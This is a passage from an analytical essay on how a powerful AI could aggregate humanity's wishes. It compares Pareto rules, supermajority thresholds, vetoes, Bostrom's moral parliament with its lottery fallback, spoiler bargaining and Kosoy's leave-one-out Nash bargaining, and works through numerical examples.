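Cederborg argues that for a large group of humans this rule would permit nothing. When readers questioned this, he gave the example of Bob, who believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics. Bob considers an AI that neglects this duty unethical, and he would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. Dave is a heretic who objects to being punished. If the AI punishes Dave, it leaves him worse off than he would have been without it, but if it doesn't, even because it does nothing at all, it leaves Bob worse off. The rule therefore forbids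 every option, however much everyone else would gain.

Ordinary hostility doesn't have this effect. Suppose the AI can bake twenty cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic, and the fanatic minds each cake a heretic gets as much as he enjoys one of his own. If he gets eleven and each heretic gets one, everyone is better off. But he needs at least as many cakes as all the heretics together, no matter how many there are, so a spiteful person can gain a lot from the rule. Bob is a harder case because no number of cakes would satisfy him.

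One reply is that Bob's wish, like that of the sect that wants unbelievers to suffer, might rest on a false belief and not survive extrapolation. Cederborg answers that Bob's objection is a value rather than a factual belief, so new facts need not change it. The objection also combines common attitudes. Many people think it is outrageous for someone with a grave duty, such as a firefighter at a burning house, to ignore it. Many also think that wrongdoers deserve punishment, and that it matters who is in charge, regardless of how well they themselves would live. Cederborg thinks a process that removed all these attitudes from Bob would rewrite his morality in ways he would find horrifying.

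Cederborg also points out that extrapolation would have to change everyone like Bob, since one such person is enough to leave the set empty. If one person in a billion still held Bob's view afterwards, we would expect about eight among eight billion people, and the chance of finding none would be roughly 1 in 3,000 if people's views were independent. They might not be independent, because everyone goes through the same kind of extrapolation, and if it changes one such person's mind it may change them all. An empty set is therefore less certain than Cederborg suggests, though designers would be taking a large risk if they relied on extrapolation to prevent it.

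They could instead compare each action with what would happen if the AI existed but did nothing. Bob could then no longer object to the AI's mere existence. Cederborg responds by imagining a second man, who shares Bob's morality but doesn't think an AI that never acts can be unethical. In this man's view, things get worse as soon as the AI does anything without punishing Dave. The rule then permits the AI only to do nothing. This second objector seems more contrived than Bob, but the rule gives contrived objectors a veto too.

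Economists avoid the difficulty by leaving such people out. Someone who calls a tax reform a Pareto improvement doesn't ask whether it upsets those who want heretics to burn in hell. Designers could similarly tell the AI to disregard any wish that other people suffer. But the AI could then do things that some people regard as terrible, and the designers would have to decide whose objections count. Cederborg doubts that this would solve the problem, because two people can hold incompatible views about what makes an AI ethical without either wishing harm to anyone.

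### The levels in between

A group could also require two thirds or nine tenths of the vote. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out a general theory of this choice in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask which rule a person would choose before knowing which side he will be on in later votes.

A person choosing a voting rule for a group has to consider two kinds of cost. The first, called external costs, is the harm he expects from decisions that others make against his interests. It is greatest if any single member can act for the whole group. For example, if any resident of a town could order repairs to his own street at the expense of all taxpayers, residents would order too many repairs. The harm falls as the rule requires more people to agree, and it reaches zero at unanimity, because he can then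 block whatever would hurt him. The second is the cost of reaching agreement, which rises with the number of people who must agree and rises very steeply near unanimity. The best rule for him is the one that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

The figures in this table are invented, but they show how the choice works in a group of 100.

| Votes required | External costs | Cost of agreement | Total | Total if external costs are ten times higher |
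|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 405 |
| 67 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 210 |
| 90 | 5 | 30 | 35 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

With the original external costs, a two-thirds rule is best. If those costs are ten times higher, the best rule requires 90 votes, and if they are a hundred times higher, it requires all 100. Buchanan and Tullock likewise argue that people will want near-unanimity for decisions that could change their basic rights or take their property, but will accept a lower requirement for most ordinary government business. Choosing the goals of a powerful AI seems to be a decision of the first kind.

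But higher stakes also make agreement harder to reach. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock explain that people benefit more from haggling when there is more to gain from a deal. Each party tries to conceal how much it wants the agreement in order to get a larger share of the surplus. An AI that could make everyone rich would create an enormous surplus to haggle over.

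Holdouts are a large part of why unanimous agreement is hard to reach. Buchanan and Tullock point out that under unanimity each voter can try to get the entire gain in return for his consent, and they expect rewards to go to whoever seems most stubborn and unreasonable. If fewer votes are required, the others can seek someone else's consent instead. They give the example of towns where any 20% of nearby property owners can block an exception to the zoning rules, so a developer needs the consent of only 80%. A stubborn owner has reason to accept an offer of compensation, because he can't be sure that enough neighbours will join his protest.

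*The Rule of Unanimity* argues that if bargaining were free, unanimity would be the best rule for every decision, because the winners could always compensate the losers. If smoke from a factory bothers its neighbours enough, they can pay its owners to install a filter, and everyone will agree to that. This argument assumes that everyone would accept some amount of compensation. The factory's owners would, but Bob wouldn't, so the Pareto-only rule would fail even if bargaining were free.

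Buchanan and Tullock also think everyone might agree at the start to let majorities decide later questions. A person who expects to win some votes and lose others can weigh his gains against his losses without comparing his utility with anyone else's. But this works only if he can't foresee his role and expects many separate decisions. A member of Cederborg's 49% who knew the majority was united would have no reason to agree. And if the vote set the AI's goals permanently, there would be no later votes for him to win.

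A higher requirement doesn't protect every minority either. If three blocs have 40%, 40% and 20% of the votes, any two of them can win under simple majority rule, so the small bloc is as useful a partner as either of the others. But if the rule requires 75%, the two large blocs can pass anything together and each can block anything alone, so the small bloc has no influence. A high requirement also favours anyone who prefers the status quo. The political scientist Douglas Rae objected to Buchanan and Tullock that when people disagree and inaction is itself a choice, no rule can secure everyone's consent. For example, if the AI could cure a disease but a minority blocks the cure, the patients have not consented to staying ill.

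Buchanan and Tullock argue that people in deeply divided societies have more to fear from each other's decisions and find it harder to agree, so these societies should decide fewer things collectively. They also favour small political units, because people can escape bad decisions by moving away. An AI that acted for all of humanity would serve the most divided community there is, and if it acted everywhere, people would have nowhere to move to. Their argument therefore supports giving such an AI few decisions to make, whichever voting rule it uses.

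### How much agreement extrapolated volition needs

Coherent extrapolated volition faces the same choice, since it acts only where people's wishes agree and somebody has to decide how much agreement is enough. In an early forum discussion of the proposal, one critic worried that a strict requirement would let a small minority who think death is good for people stop the AI from helping anyone live longer, while a lax one might let 99% of humanity agree to kill the other 1% for fun. He added that the AI could make both mistakes, on different questions, and that the designers would have to set the initial requirement themselves.

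A defender of the proposal expected people to agree strongly on leaving others alone, which would make the choice between majority rule and unanimity less important. The critic doubted this, pointing out that many religious believers today want to convert others by force. Both were attracted to extrapolating the wishes of only a small group of trusted people, because those wishes would probably include respect for everyone else. But the critic noted that this conflicts with the defender's optimism, since the small group is no safer if all of humanity would reach much the same conclusions.

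Yudkowsky's 2004 essay proposed that "It should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence." The extrapolated people could stop the AI fairly easily if they foresaw that its plan would be regretted, but the AI would need much wider and more confident agreement before taking positive action. This is a sensible precaution when the danger comes from the AI's own actions. Cederborg's 51%, for instance, might well fail to meet the requirement.

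However, the asymmetry gives less help to people who need the AI to act. Suppose humanity's extrapolated wishes conflict over whether to protect, persecute or ignore an unpopular minority. The AI will then not join in the persecution, but it may not prevent it either. The minority would be safe only if the AI did something for everyone that also protected them, such as preventing all violence. A low threshold for blocking also gives small groups more power to hold up good plans, and Yudkowsky's rule doesn't include a specific threshold.

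### Limiting vetoes by subject or by reasons

Several divided societies give their main communities vetoes, and their experience is useful evidence of how people use this power. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) examines vetoes in places including Belgium, Bosnia and Northern Ireland. The vetoes are meant to protect a community's "vital" interests, such as its language and religion or its members' access to housing and jobs. But a party with a veto has an incentive to call more and more issues vital.

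In Northern Ireland, thirty members of the Assembly could sign a "petition of concern" against a proposal, which could trigger a vote requiring support from both the unionist and nationalist communities. Members submitted 159 petitions between 1998 and 2017, including repeated petitions on the same bill and a few that were invalid. Some concerned subjects that plausibly mattered more to one community, such as the Irish language (nine petitions) and flags (four). But nineteen were on welfare reform, five on same-sex marriage and two on abortion. The Democratic Unionist Party submitted both petitions on abortion, although unionists aren't the only people who oppose it. The party's leader said that Irish nationalists had written to say they would vote for the party because of its position on abortion.

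One remedy is to limit vetoes to a fixed list of subjects. This is easy to understand, but *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* raises two practical problems. First, the parties have a reason to make the list as long as possible when they draw it up. Second, their interests will change, but a constitutional list is hard to revise, and reopening it could cause the deadlock it was meant to prevent.

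For an AI, the list might contain only one subject: what the AI wants for the person who holds the veto. Cederborg thinks each person should have meaningful influence over the goals an AI adopts about them, and says that none of the group proposals he examines provides this. With such a veto, Dave could block his own punishment, and Bob could not block Dave's escape. This removes the main conflict between them, but many disputes are over things people share. A dam may flood Dave's valley and supply water to Bob's city, and both could say the decision is about them.

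The paper favors the other remedy, a duty to justify each veto. A community could still judge for itself how much an issue matters, but it would also have to give reasons the rest of society could accept, based on principles such as equality or on human rights law. If it couldn't, the proposal would go to an ordinary majority vote. Under a similar test for an AI, Dave could appeal to a general right not to be tortured, but Bob's veto would fail because he would have to rely on a religious doctrine that Dave doesn't share.

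Northern Ireland moved in this direction in 2020. Each petition now needs a written statement of its grounds, and a valid one starts a fourteen-day consideration period. Nobody submitted a petition in the following two years. This is only weak evidence about the effect of the new test, because in February 2022 the Democratic Unionist Party used a power the reform had left untouched to bring down the whole government in a dispute over post-Brexit trade. Designers who limit one veto would therefore need to check whether the same group can get its way by another route, such as withdrawing from the project.

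Under Belgium's "alarm bell" procedure, either of the two main language groups in the federal parliament can suspend a proposal for thirty days if it thinks the proposal will harm its vital interests. The government then has to look for a solution acceptable to both groups, and if it fails, it will almost certainly have to resign. The groups rarely use this power, even though they don't have to justify doing so. This is weak evidence that groups don't need to be required to give reasons where abuse would hurt everyone, including the group that complains.

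Someone also has to judge whether the reasons are good enough. In Bosnia, the Constitutional Court can review one kind of veto, and politicians use that kind much less often than another that needs no review. But Bosnian Serb parties have contested the court's decisions and hindered the appointment of replacement judges. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* suggests human rights commissions as an alternative, since people may see them as less political, though their rulings usually aren't binding, so a community could ignore them. If the AI itself were the judge, whoever designed its test for good reasons would have much of the power that the vetoes were supposed to spread.

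A fair judge may also allow a proposal that causes real harm. In the paper's example, a proposal would let local councils allocate public housing, and a community opposes it because councils have discriminated against that community in the past. Human rights law protects housing but doesn't specify which level of government should allocate it, so the veto fails, even though the councils might discriminate again. If they do, the community can go to court. It might have no such remedy against a powerful AI, so the judge would need to take predictions of harm more seriously. But a holdout could easily invent such a prediction.

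## A parliament that falls back on a lottery

A united majority has no reason to compromise when it knows it will win, and a veto gives one stubborn person power over everybody else. In *Moral uncertainty*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a procedure that might avoid both problems. The groups bargain before a lottery in which each group's chance of winning is proportional to its size. Bostrom designed it for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Yudkowsky later proposed using it for an AI that serves all of humanity, where it turned out to have a serious flaw.

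### Delegates of rival theories

Bostrom imagines that each moral theory a person finds plausible sends delegates to a parliament in her head, in proportion to how likely she thinks the theory is to be true. The delegates trade support with each other and vote, and she does what they decide. Someone might have 90% confidence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, which tells people to produce as much happiness as possible. Bostrom expects her parliament to let her live selfishly, except that she might donate part of her income to research on threats to human survival. The utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other questions in exchange for that donation.

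With ordinary voting, the egoists could outvote the other delegates every time, leaving them no influence to give up. So Bostrom has the delegates act as if a lottery will settle each vote, with an option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. In fact the parliament always takes the option with the most votes, but the delegates don't know this. The person therefore never has to act on an unlucky draw. Bostrom calls the model a kind of metaphor and doesn't think it is exactly right.

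Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed this idea further. In their main example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% confidence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie, and 30% that vertebrates matter too but clams don't, which favours the linguine. She gives 10% to the view that all animals matter, which favours the curry, and 20% to a rule against ever eating pork. She would eat the pie if she followed her most probable theory, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord judge, without calculating it, that the parliament would choose the curry, because it is the only dish to which no delegate strongly objects. The human-welfare delegates would presumably want something in return on another question, since they like the curry least.

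Voting theorists call a similar lottery "random dictator". Newberry and Ord avoid the name because their delegates bargain first and may all vote for a compromise. But if the bargaining fails, the delegates are left with what bargaining theory calls a random-dictator fallback, in which each votes for his own favourite and one of them, drawn by lot, gets everything he wants.

### The Nash version

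Bostrom doesn't say how the delegates reach a deal. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, fill the gap with a weighted Nash solution. If the person has confidence pᵢ in theory i, the option is worth uᵢ according to that theory, and the fallback is worth dᵢ, she should choose the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

A more probable theory has a larger exponent, which moves the result closer to the option that theory ranks highest. Splitting a theory into two identical copies, each with half the probability, doesn't change the result, because the two exponents add up to the original one.

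The formula needs a fallback, and this is harder to supply. Real negotiators can ask what would happen if they walked out, but theories don't really negotiate, so there is no such fact to discover. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever fallback makes the method give good advice, and list some natural candidates:

- The worst outcome for each theory, either among all the available options or only among the Pareto-optimal ones.
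- The random-dictator lottery.
- Something fixed from outside, such as doing nothing.

One of their examples shows how much this can matter. Abdullah gives out grants and is unsure whether animals count morally or only humans. He has applications for cash transfers, vegan leaflets and the eradication of a disease. These are worth 10, 20 and 15 if animals count, and 10, 0 and 9 if only humans do. A fourth applicant wants to inject rats with random chemicals, which is worth −50 if animals count and 0 if only humans do. Nobody would fund this, so it seems the fourth application shouldn't affect the choice among the others.

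Suppose Abdullah is evenly divided and the fallback is each theory's worst outcome. Without the rat proposal, the fallback is (10, 0), and the Nash solution is to eradicate the disease, where the gains are 5 and 9. With the rat proposal, the fallback drops to (−50, 0). Cash transfers now have a product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for eradicating the disease, so the money goes to cash transfers. The mere possibility of the rat experiment has weakened the bargaining position of the theory on which animals count. (The arithmetic is an illustration, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt draw the general lesson that options like this shouldn't shift the fallback.)

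The random-dictator fallback passes this test because the rat experiment is neither theory's top option, so no dictator would choose it. This advantage holds only if no theory's top option is terrible by the others' standards.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also ask whether a theory with a probability of only 1% could ever win outright against one with 99%. It can, if the fallback is much worse for the probable theory than for the improbable one. Suppose the choice is between the two theories' favourites, and each theory's unit is the gap between those two options on its own scale. The improbable theory wins completely if the fallback is no worse for it than losing, but more than 99 units worse than losing for the probable theory. A lottery between these two options can't produce such a fallback, since it is never worse for either theory than losing. That requires a third option, which one theory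 would choose if it alone decided and which would be a disaster for the other.

They find no compelling reason to prefer any one fallback. In the 2019 draft they tentatively rank the approach below its main rival, which multiplies each theory's verdict by its probability and adds up the results. The version they published in 2024 is more neutral. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, quote its conclusion that the approach is neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

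### Why the lottery makes a majority negotiate

To use the parliament for an AI, designers would replace the theories with people. Each person would get a delegate to represent their extrapolated wishes, and the delegates would bargain as if a lottery will settle their votes. Yudkowsky suggested this as a way to carry out coherent extrapolated volition.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* explains how this affects a majority that would mildly enjoy persecuting everyone else. Suppose each member of a 51% majority values a world with the persecution at 1 and the same world without it at 0.99. (These numbers, like those in the model below, are invented.) Under majority rule, the AI carries out the persecution. Under the lottery, there is a 49% chance that the other side wins and chooses a world that ignores the majority, which its members value at 0. Without a deal, their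 expected value is therefore only 0.51, so they would accept a compromise worth 0.9, even though it requires them to give up the persecution and make further concessions.

Even a very large majority has some reason to bargain with a small minority, and a larger minority can get more. This seems fair, and it doesn't require anyone to compare utilities between people. Newberry and Ord recommend the lottery for moral theories for the same reason. Every side has an incentive to make concessions until the draw contains no ballots it strongly wants to avoid.

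### What spoilers can demand

That incentive also makes the lottery dangerous. Cederborg imagines a man called Bill who believes that all other people deserve to suffer. If Bill's delegate votes for universal suffering, the others face a small chance that the lottery will select it, and the only way to change his vote is to give him something. The worse the harm he wants, the more they will concede to avoid it. Cederborg concludes that the greatest advantage goes to whoever wants the AI to hurt everyone else as much as possible.

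Bill is a spoiler, but a rule against tactical threats would not stop him, because his delegate only reports what he wants.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to his Arbital page in 2023. He wrote that if 1% of people would prefer to create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, "they can steal the entire future". He considers this more than enough reason to reject the random-dictator fallback. He also wrote that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement extrapolated volition.

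A simple model shows where this result comes from. Let p be the spoilers' share of the population, and let everyone else agree about what they want. The others value controlling all the resources at 1, having nothing at 0, and the harm at −h. The spoilers also value controlling all the resources at 1, but a spoiler who won the lottery would spend everything on the harm, which he values equally. If the talks fail, the others can expect

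(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−h) = 1 − p − ph.

For p = 1% and h = 100, this is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. Getting nothing is worth 0, so the others would rather give up everything than face the lottery.

If a deal gives the spoilers control of a share s of the resources and they harm nobody, the others are left with 1 − s, so they will accept any s up to p + ph. The spoilers' fallback is p, so they want at least that. In the example, the spoilers want at least 1%, and the others would give up as much as 101%, which is more than all the resources.

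So the spoilers can demand the entire future, as Yudkowsky wrote. Whether they get it depends on how the bargaining works. If the two blocs count as equal parties, the Nash rule maximises

(s − p) × (p + ph − s),

which peaks halfway between the two limits, at p + ph/2. That gives the spoilers 51% of the resources. If every person has the same weight, the first factor gets the exponent p and the second 1 − p. The solution is then only a fraction p of the way along, at p + p²h, and the spoilers get 2%.

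The table gives the results for other levels of harm when 1% of people are spoilers.

| Harm h | The others' fallback | Most the spoilers can demand | Nash, two equal blocs | Nash, one weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 11% | 6% | 1.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 100% | 51% | 2% |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| 9,900 | −98.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

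In the first row, the minority only wants the resources for itself, and it gets exactly its share of the population, 1%. Anything above that is a reward for wanting to hurt people. Under either version of the Nash rule, this reward is proportional to h until the resources run out.

One weight per person most closely matches Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula, where the exponents are probabilities. Their condition for an improbable theory to win outright also gives h = 9,900 here. By this measure, the spoilers only double their share, so Yudkowsky's numbers are less alarming than his conclusion. But Bostrom's parliament doesn't specify a bargaining rule, so it doesn't guarantee this milder result.

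It isn't clear that 100 is the right number either. Since utilities represent preferences between gambles, h = 100 means a person with nothing would accept a gamble between Heaven and Hell if the chance of Hell was below 1 in 101. At h = 9,900, she would accept it only if the chance was below 1 in 9,901. Many people might refuse the gamble even at those odds, if Hell means the worst suffering a superintelligent AI could produce. If 10% of people were spoilers, they would get everything at h = 90, even with one weight per person.

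### How much depends on the assumptions

The model assumes that the parties can divide the resources. If they can't, they could agree on a gamble instead, such as a 51% chance that the spoilers control everything. When utility is proportional to resources, the Nash rule treats this gamble as exactly as good as giving the spoilers 51% of the resources. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the rule, because they doubt that people who like to split their donations between two causes would be just as happy to toss a coin and send everything to one of them.

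The other important assumption is that the spoilers value controlling everything as much as inflicting the harm. If they care less about resources, they need more of them to be satisfied. For example, if controlling everything is worth only a tenth as much to them as the harm, they need 10% of the resources just to match a 1% chance of inflicting it. With one weight per person, their share at h = 100 then rises from 2% to about 11%. If controlling everything is worth less than a hundredth as much as the harm, no amount of resources will satisfy them, and no deal of this kind is possible.

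The other 99% are better off if the talks fail. The parliament only pretends to hold a lottery, so the option with the most votes wins. That is the option the 99% prefer, and they lose nothing. If the talks succeed, they give up real resources to avoid a Hell that was never going to happen. Designers could hold a real lottery instead, but then a failure to agree would mean a 1% chance of Hell.

Newberry and Ord admit that delegates in a real parliament would see through the pretence, at least over time. They can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't, and an AI could do the same with simulated ones. But those delegates would represent real people, and a government that had to approve the procedure would know that the lottery is a fiction. It could reasonably ask why its citizens should make concessions to avoid losing a lottery that won't be held.

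### Whether such wishes would survive

Extrapolation might remove wishes like Bill's. On Arbital, Yudkowsky describes someone who wants revenge on the Capulets but might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. He also describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and thinks his motives are good, until he sees a printout of his emotions and finds a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them.

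This would help even if it worked only on some people. If extrapolation changed nine in ten spoilers, p would fall from 1% to 0.1%. At h = 100, their share with one weight per person would fall from 2% to 0.11%, barely above their proportion of the population. Between two equal blocs, it would still be 5.1%, about fifty times that proportion. The remaining spoilers would presumably be those whose wish rests on a settled moral view, and they might also be the ones who want the worst harm.

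The parliament seems to work well for moral uncertainty, but this seems to be poor evidence about how it would work with people. Cederborg agrees that the flaw exists in principle for moral theories too, because a theory that demanded as much harm as possible to another theory would dominate the parliament. But he thinks it would be very surprising to find such a theory among those that a normal person takes seriously, whereas some people in any very large group will certainly want to hurt others.

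Newberry and Ord argue that no theory can gain influence just by treating more decisions as high-stakes, because its number of seats depends only on its probability. Kaczmarek and colleagues make the related point that multiplying all of one theory's numbers by ten doesn't change the Nash rule's result. Neither argument protects anyone from Bill, because his advantage comes from the others' utility functions rather than from exaggerating how much he wants the harm. In those functions, Hell is much worse than Heaven is good, and rescaling doesn't change that ratio.

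### Shares instead of a lottery

Kaczmarek and colleagues base their fallback on a market. Each theory's representative gets a share of the person's money, in proportion to the person's confidence in that theory, and may spend it as she likes. In one example, Jane splits her confidence evenly between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. Without a deal, half her savings would go to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, and the two would cancel out. Both representatives see some value in bed nets against malaria, so they agree to spend all the savings on those. For choices that can't be divided, each representative gets a lottery ticket instead.

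Shares like these look safer than a random dictator because nobody would ever control the whole world. But the spoilers would keep their advantage if, as Yudkowsky assumes, the same resources can produce 100 times as much harm as good. With 1% of the resources, the spoilers could do harm worth −1 to the others, who would produce 0.99 with the rest. The others' fallback is again −0.01, so the spoilers can demand as much as before.

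In a real market, however, owning something doesn't give you the right to torture people with it. Designers could put the same limit on each person's share, so that Bill would have nothing to sell. But they would have to decide what counts as harm, and Bill would object that a rule against deserved punishment takes his opponents' side.

The obvious fixes bring back earlier problems. Removing the lottery makes a united majority certain to win again, and limiting the AI to Pareto improvements may leave it with no permitted actions. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has suggested keeping the bargaining but replacing the lottery with a fallback that leaves each person out in turn.

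## A fallback that leaves each person out in turn

Under the lottery, Bill could demand concessions because the others faced a small chance that he would decide everything. Kosoy keeps the Nash rule but starts the bargaining from what the group would do if one of its members were missing. This removes most of a single spoiler's advantage, but many spoilers can still do great damage.

### Two simpler fallbacks

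Kosoy first considers giving each person her maximin payoff, which is the most she can guarantee herself whatever the others do. If Alice is one of eight billion people, this is the best she can do when everyone else works together to make things as bad as possible for her. Kosoy finds this an unhealthy starting point. It would probably also give the worst deals to the people whom others could hurt most.

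A commenter defended the maximin fallback, arguing that nobody can end up below it and that almost any agreement improves on it. But the guarantee isn't worth much because, as Kosoy replied, few people could survive alone, so not existing is usually about as good as the maximin payoff and can be far better.

The other candidate is a world without people. If one person wants nobody to exist, this fallback already gives him what he wants, so no Pareto improvement is possible and the world stays empty. Kosoy thinks most choices of fallback have the same problem.

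She had earlier used a similar fallback, in which everyone dies, because she expected a badly designed AI to kill everyone if people failed to build a good one. To stop one person from blocking every agreement, she suggested removing extreme outliers before the bargaining. A reader asked what rule would identify the outliers. He doubted they would just be confused people, since antinatalists, for example, often reason their way to their position. A fallback that works even with outliers included would make such a rule unnecessary.

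### Building up from smaller groups

Kosoy's definition is recursive, meaning that the answer for each group depends on the answers for smaller ones.

1. For one person, the AI chooses whatever that person likes best.
2. For two people, it finds the best outcome for each of them without the other. A person's fallback is the lower of her payoffs in those two outcomes, and the AI applies the Nash rule from there.
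3. For three people, it leaves out each person in turn, which gives three pairs whose best outcomes it has already found. A person's fallback is her lowest payoff across all three, including the one that leaves her out.
4. It continues in this way until it reaches the full group.

If being left out is worth 0 to both Ada and Ben, leaving out Ben gives (10, 0) and leaving out Ada gives (0, 4). Each person's lower payoff is 0, so the fallback is (0, 0) and the solution is (5, 2), as before.

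If each person's fallback is her lowest payoff across the best outcomes that leave one person out, at least one possible world always gives everyone at least their fallback. The best outcome without Ben is an example, because each person's payoff there is one of the payoffs from which her lowest is taken. If each person's fallback were instead her payoff from the world without her, the fallbacks would come from different worlds, and perhaps no single world could match them all.

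The method needs no money or other means of transferring utility, but it needs everyone's utility function, including how people value worlds in which some of them don't exist. Kosoy believes that threats don't affect the result, because the definition doesn't depend on how anyone would act to hurt the others. A group of thirty people contains more than a billion smaller groups, so the calculation for all of humanity would be enormous, and an AI could only approximate the answer.

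### One person who wants nobody to exist

Kosoy's main example has n selfish people and one spoiler, and the only question is who exists. A selfish person gets 1 if she exists and 0 if she doesn't. The spoiler's payoff is minus the number of people who exist, so he would most like nobody to exist.

Suppose n = 1 and the selfish person is Alice. If the bargaining leaves out the spoiler, Alice exists, which is worth 1 to her and −1 to him. If it leaves out Alice, the spoiler chooses an empty world, which is worth 0 to both. The fallback is therefore 0 for Alice and −1 for the spoiler. If Alice exists with probability q, she gains q over the fallback and he gains 1 − q. The product of their gains, q(1 − q), is largest at q = 1/2.

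Adding Carol makes n = 2. Without the spoiler, both women exist, so his fallback is −2. Without Carol, the group is the same pair as before, so Alice exists with probability 1/2 and Carol's fallback is 0. Alice's fallback is also 0. If each woman exists with probability q, the product is q × q × (2 − 2q), which peaks at q = 2/3.

With n selfish people, the product is qⁿ × (n − nq), and the solution is q = n/(n + 1). In a group of 99 selfish people and one spoiler, each selfish person has a 99% chance of existing. However large the group is, the spoiler gets an expected number of missing people just under one, with the risk shared equally among the selfish people.

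Kosoy notes that altruists do even better than selfish people. Suppose Alice and Carol each want as many altruists as possible to exist. If Alice is missing, Carol still exists half the time, which Alice values, so her fallback rises from 0 to 1/2. She now has less to lose from a failure to agree. If m is the expected number of altruists, the product is (m − 1/2)² × (2 − m), which peaks at m = 1.5. Each then exists with probability 75%, compared with 67% before. (Kosoy's general formula for altruists would give 83%, but this doesn't seem to follow from her definition as she states it.)

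### A hundred thousand such people

Kosoy's example contains only one spoiler, but the same steps work for k of them. If the AI leaves out one, the other k − 1 are still there and have already reduced each selfish person's chance of existing. Call that reduced chance r. A spoiler's fallback is then −nr, and the product is

qⁿ × (nr − nq)ᵏ.

This peaks at q = r × n/(n + k). With no spoilers the chance is 1, and each additional spoiler multiplies it by another fraction, so the result is

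q = n/(n + 1) × n/(n + 2) × … × n/(n + k).

| Selfish people | Spoilers | Chance that each selfish person exists |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 98 | 2 | 97% |
| 90 | 10 | 56% |
| 980 | 20 | 81% |
| 9,800 | 200 | 13% |

In the three rows where spoilers make up 2% of the group, the chance of existing falls from 97% to 13% as the group grows. Among eight billion people, about 105,000 spoilers, or one person in 76,000, would halve everyone's chance. That is far below the 1% in Yudkowsky's objection to the lottery. The assumptions are extreme, since the spoilers want only an empty world and the others have nothing else to offer them. Still, a method that protects people from one outlier may not protect them from a bloc.

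The damage compounds because when the AI leaves out one spoiler, the rest remain. If the AI left out all ten spoilers in the third row at once, each would have a fallback of −90, and the selfish people would exist with probability 90%, which matches their share of the group. But the AI would then have to decide who belongs to which bloc.

*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) measures each person's gain from an individual fallback, but requires the agreement to respect what groups could get on their own. That requirement can't simply replace Kosoy's fallback. Without the other group, the ninety would all exist and the ten would have an empty world, and no agreement gives both groups that much. Designers would instead have to ask what each group could secure while the other was still there.

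### Leaving out people or only their wishes

A commenter objected to calculating with worlds in which real people don't exist, and worried that the method makes it acceptable to remove people. Kosoy answered that the AI considers such outcomes but chooses them only if enough people prefer them strongly enough. Her own example partly undermines this reply, because one person's preference is enough to expose everyone to a small risk.

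Kosoy also offered a variant that leaves out a person's wishes instead of the person. To leave out Dave's wishes, the AI works out what it would do if it served only the others, with Dave still alive. The AI then doesn't have to imagine a world without him, but she acknowledged that this variant could give people fallbacks worse than death, because some of the others may want to hurt them.

The difference can be large. Suppose Dave gets 1 if he lives in peace, 0 if he doesn't exist and −100 if the AI tortures him. A fanatic gets 1 if the AI tortures Dave and 0 otherwise. Under the original definition, both get 0 if Dave is left out, and under the Nash rule the AI tortures Dave with a probability of 1 in 202 (about 0.5%). Under the variant, the AI does what the fanatic wants if Dave is left out, so Dave's fallback drops to −100 and the probability of torture rises to one half.

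Kosoy defended the variant by saying that it still gives nobody a reason to hurt people to get a better deal. That doesn't help Dave, because the fanatic wants to hurt him anyway.

### Private utopias

Kosoy agreed that it might be better to discount "nosy" preferences. The AI would then give little weight to Alice's views on what Bob's life should be like when they conflict with what Bob wants. This discounts the spoiler's wish directly instead of using a fallback to limit its effect.

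Kosoy pictures the result as a private utopia for each person, as isolated from the others as that person wants. People could invite each other in, form groups with shared utopias, or live among new people created by the AI. She presents this as a lower bound on what a reasonable bargain would achieve. She thinks most people care little about what happens far away from them, so they would lose little by leaving others alone. She is also wary of giving majorities more power, because most people might, for example, be disgusted by gay sex and want to prevent it everywhere. She would rather put up with distant things she dislikes than let other people control her life.

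Critics objected that much of human life consists of competing for status, which is hard to do alone, and that some people might fill their utopias with low-status people to dominate. Kosoy accepted that this could happen and would be bad, though she still preferred it to extinction. Her rule would forbid simulating anyone who was alive at the start without their consent, but it would not protect people the AI creates. Those people are in the same position as the artificial people in Yudkowsky's case of the selfish majority.

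Another objection is that private utopias might waste most of the universe's resources by utilitarian standards. Kosoy replied that hardly anyone is a utilitarian. She said she wants a settlement that is much better than extinction, and good enough that nobody would start a war or an AI race to get a better one. This makes the proposal a candidate for a first agreement, even if few people would call it the best possible future.

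But a bargain might not produce private utopias. One critic asked what would happen if a large bloc wanted to simulate a particular person to punish him, and only he and a few others objected. The bloc might agree on a rule that protects everyone except him.

Kosoy responded with a procedure in two rounds. For the first round, the AI rewrites each person's utility function as though everyone else's experiences were already exactly as that person would like. In symbols, if xᵢ stands for person i's own experiences, x₋ᵢ for everyone else's, and y for facts that nobody observes directly, her utility u becomes

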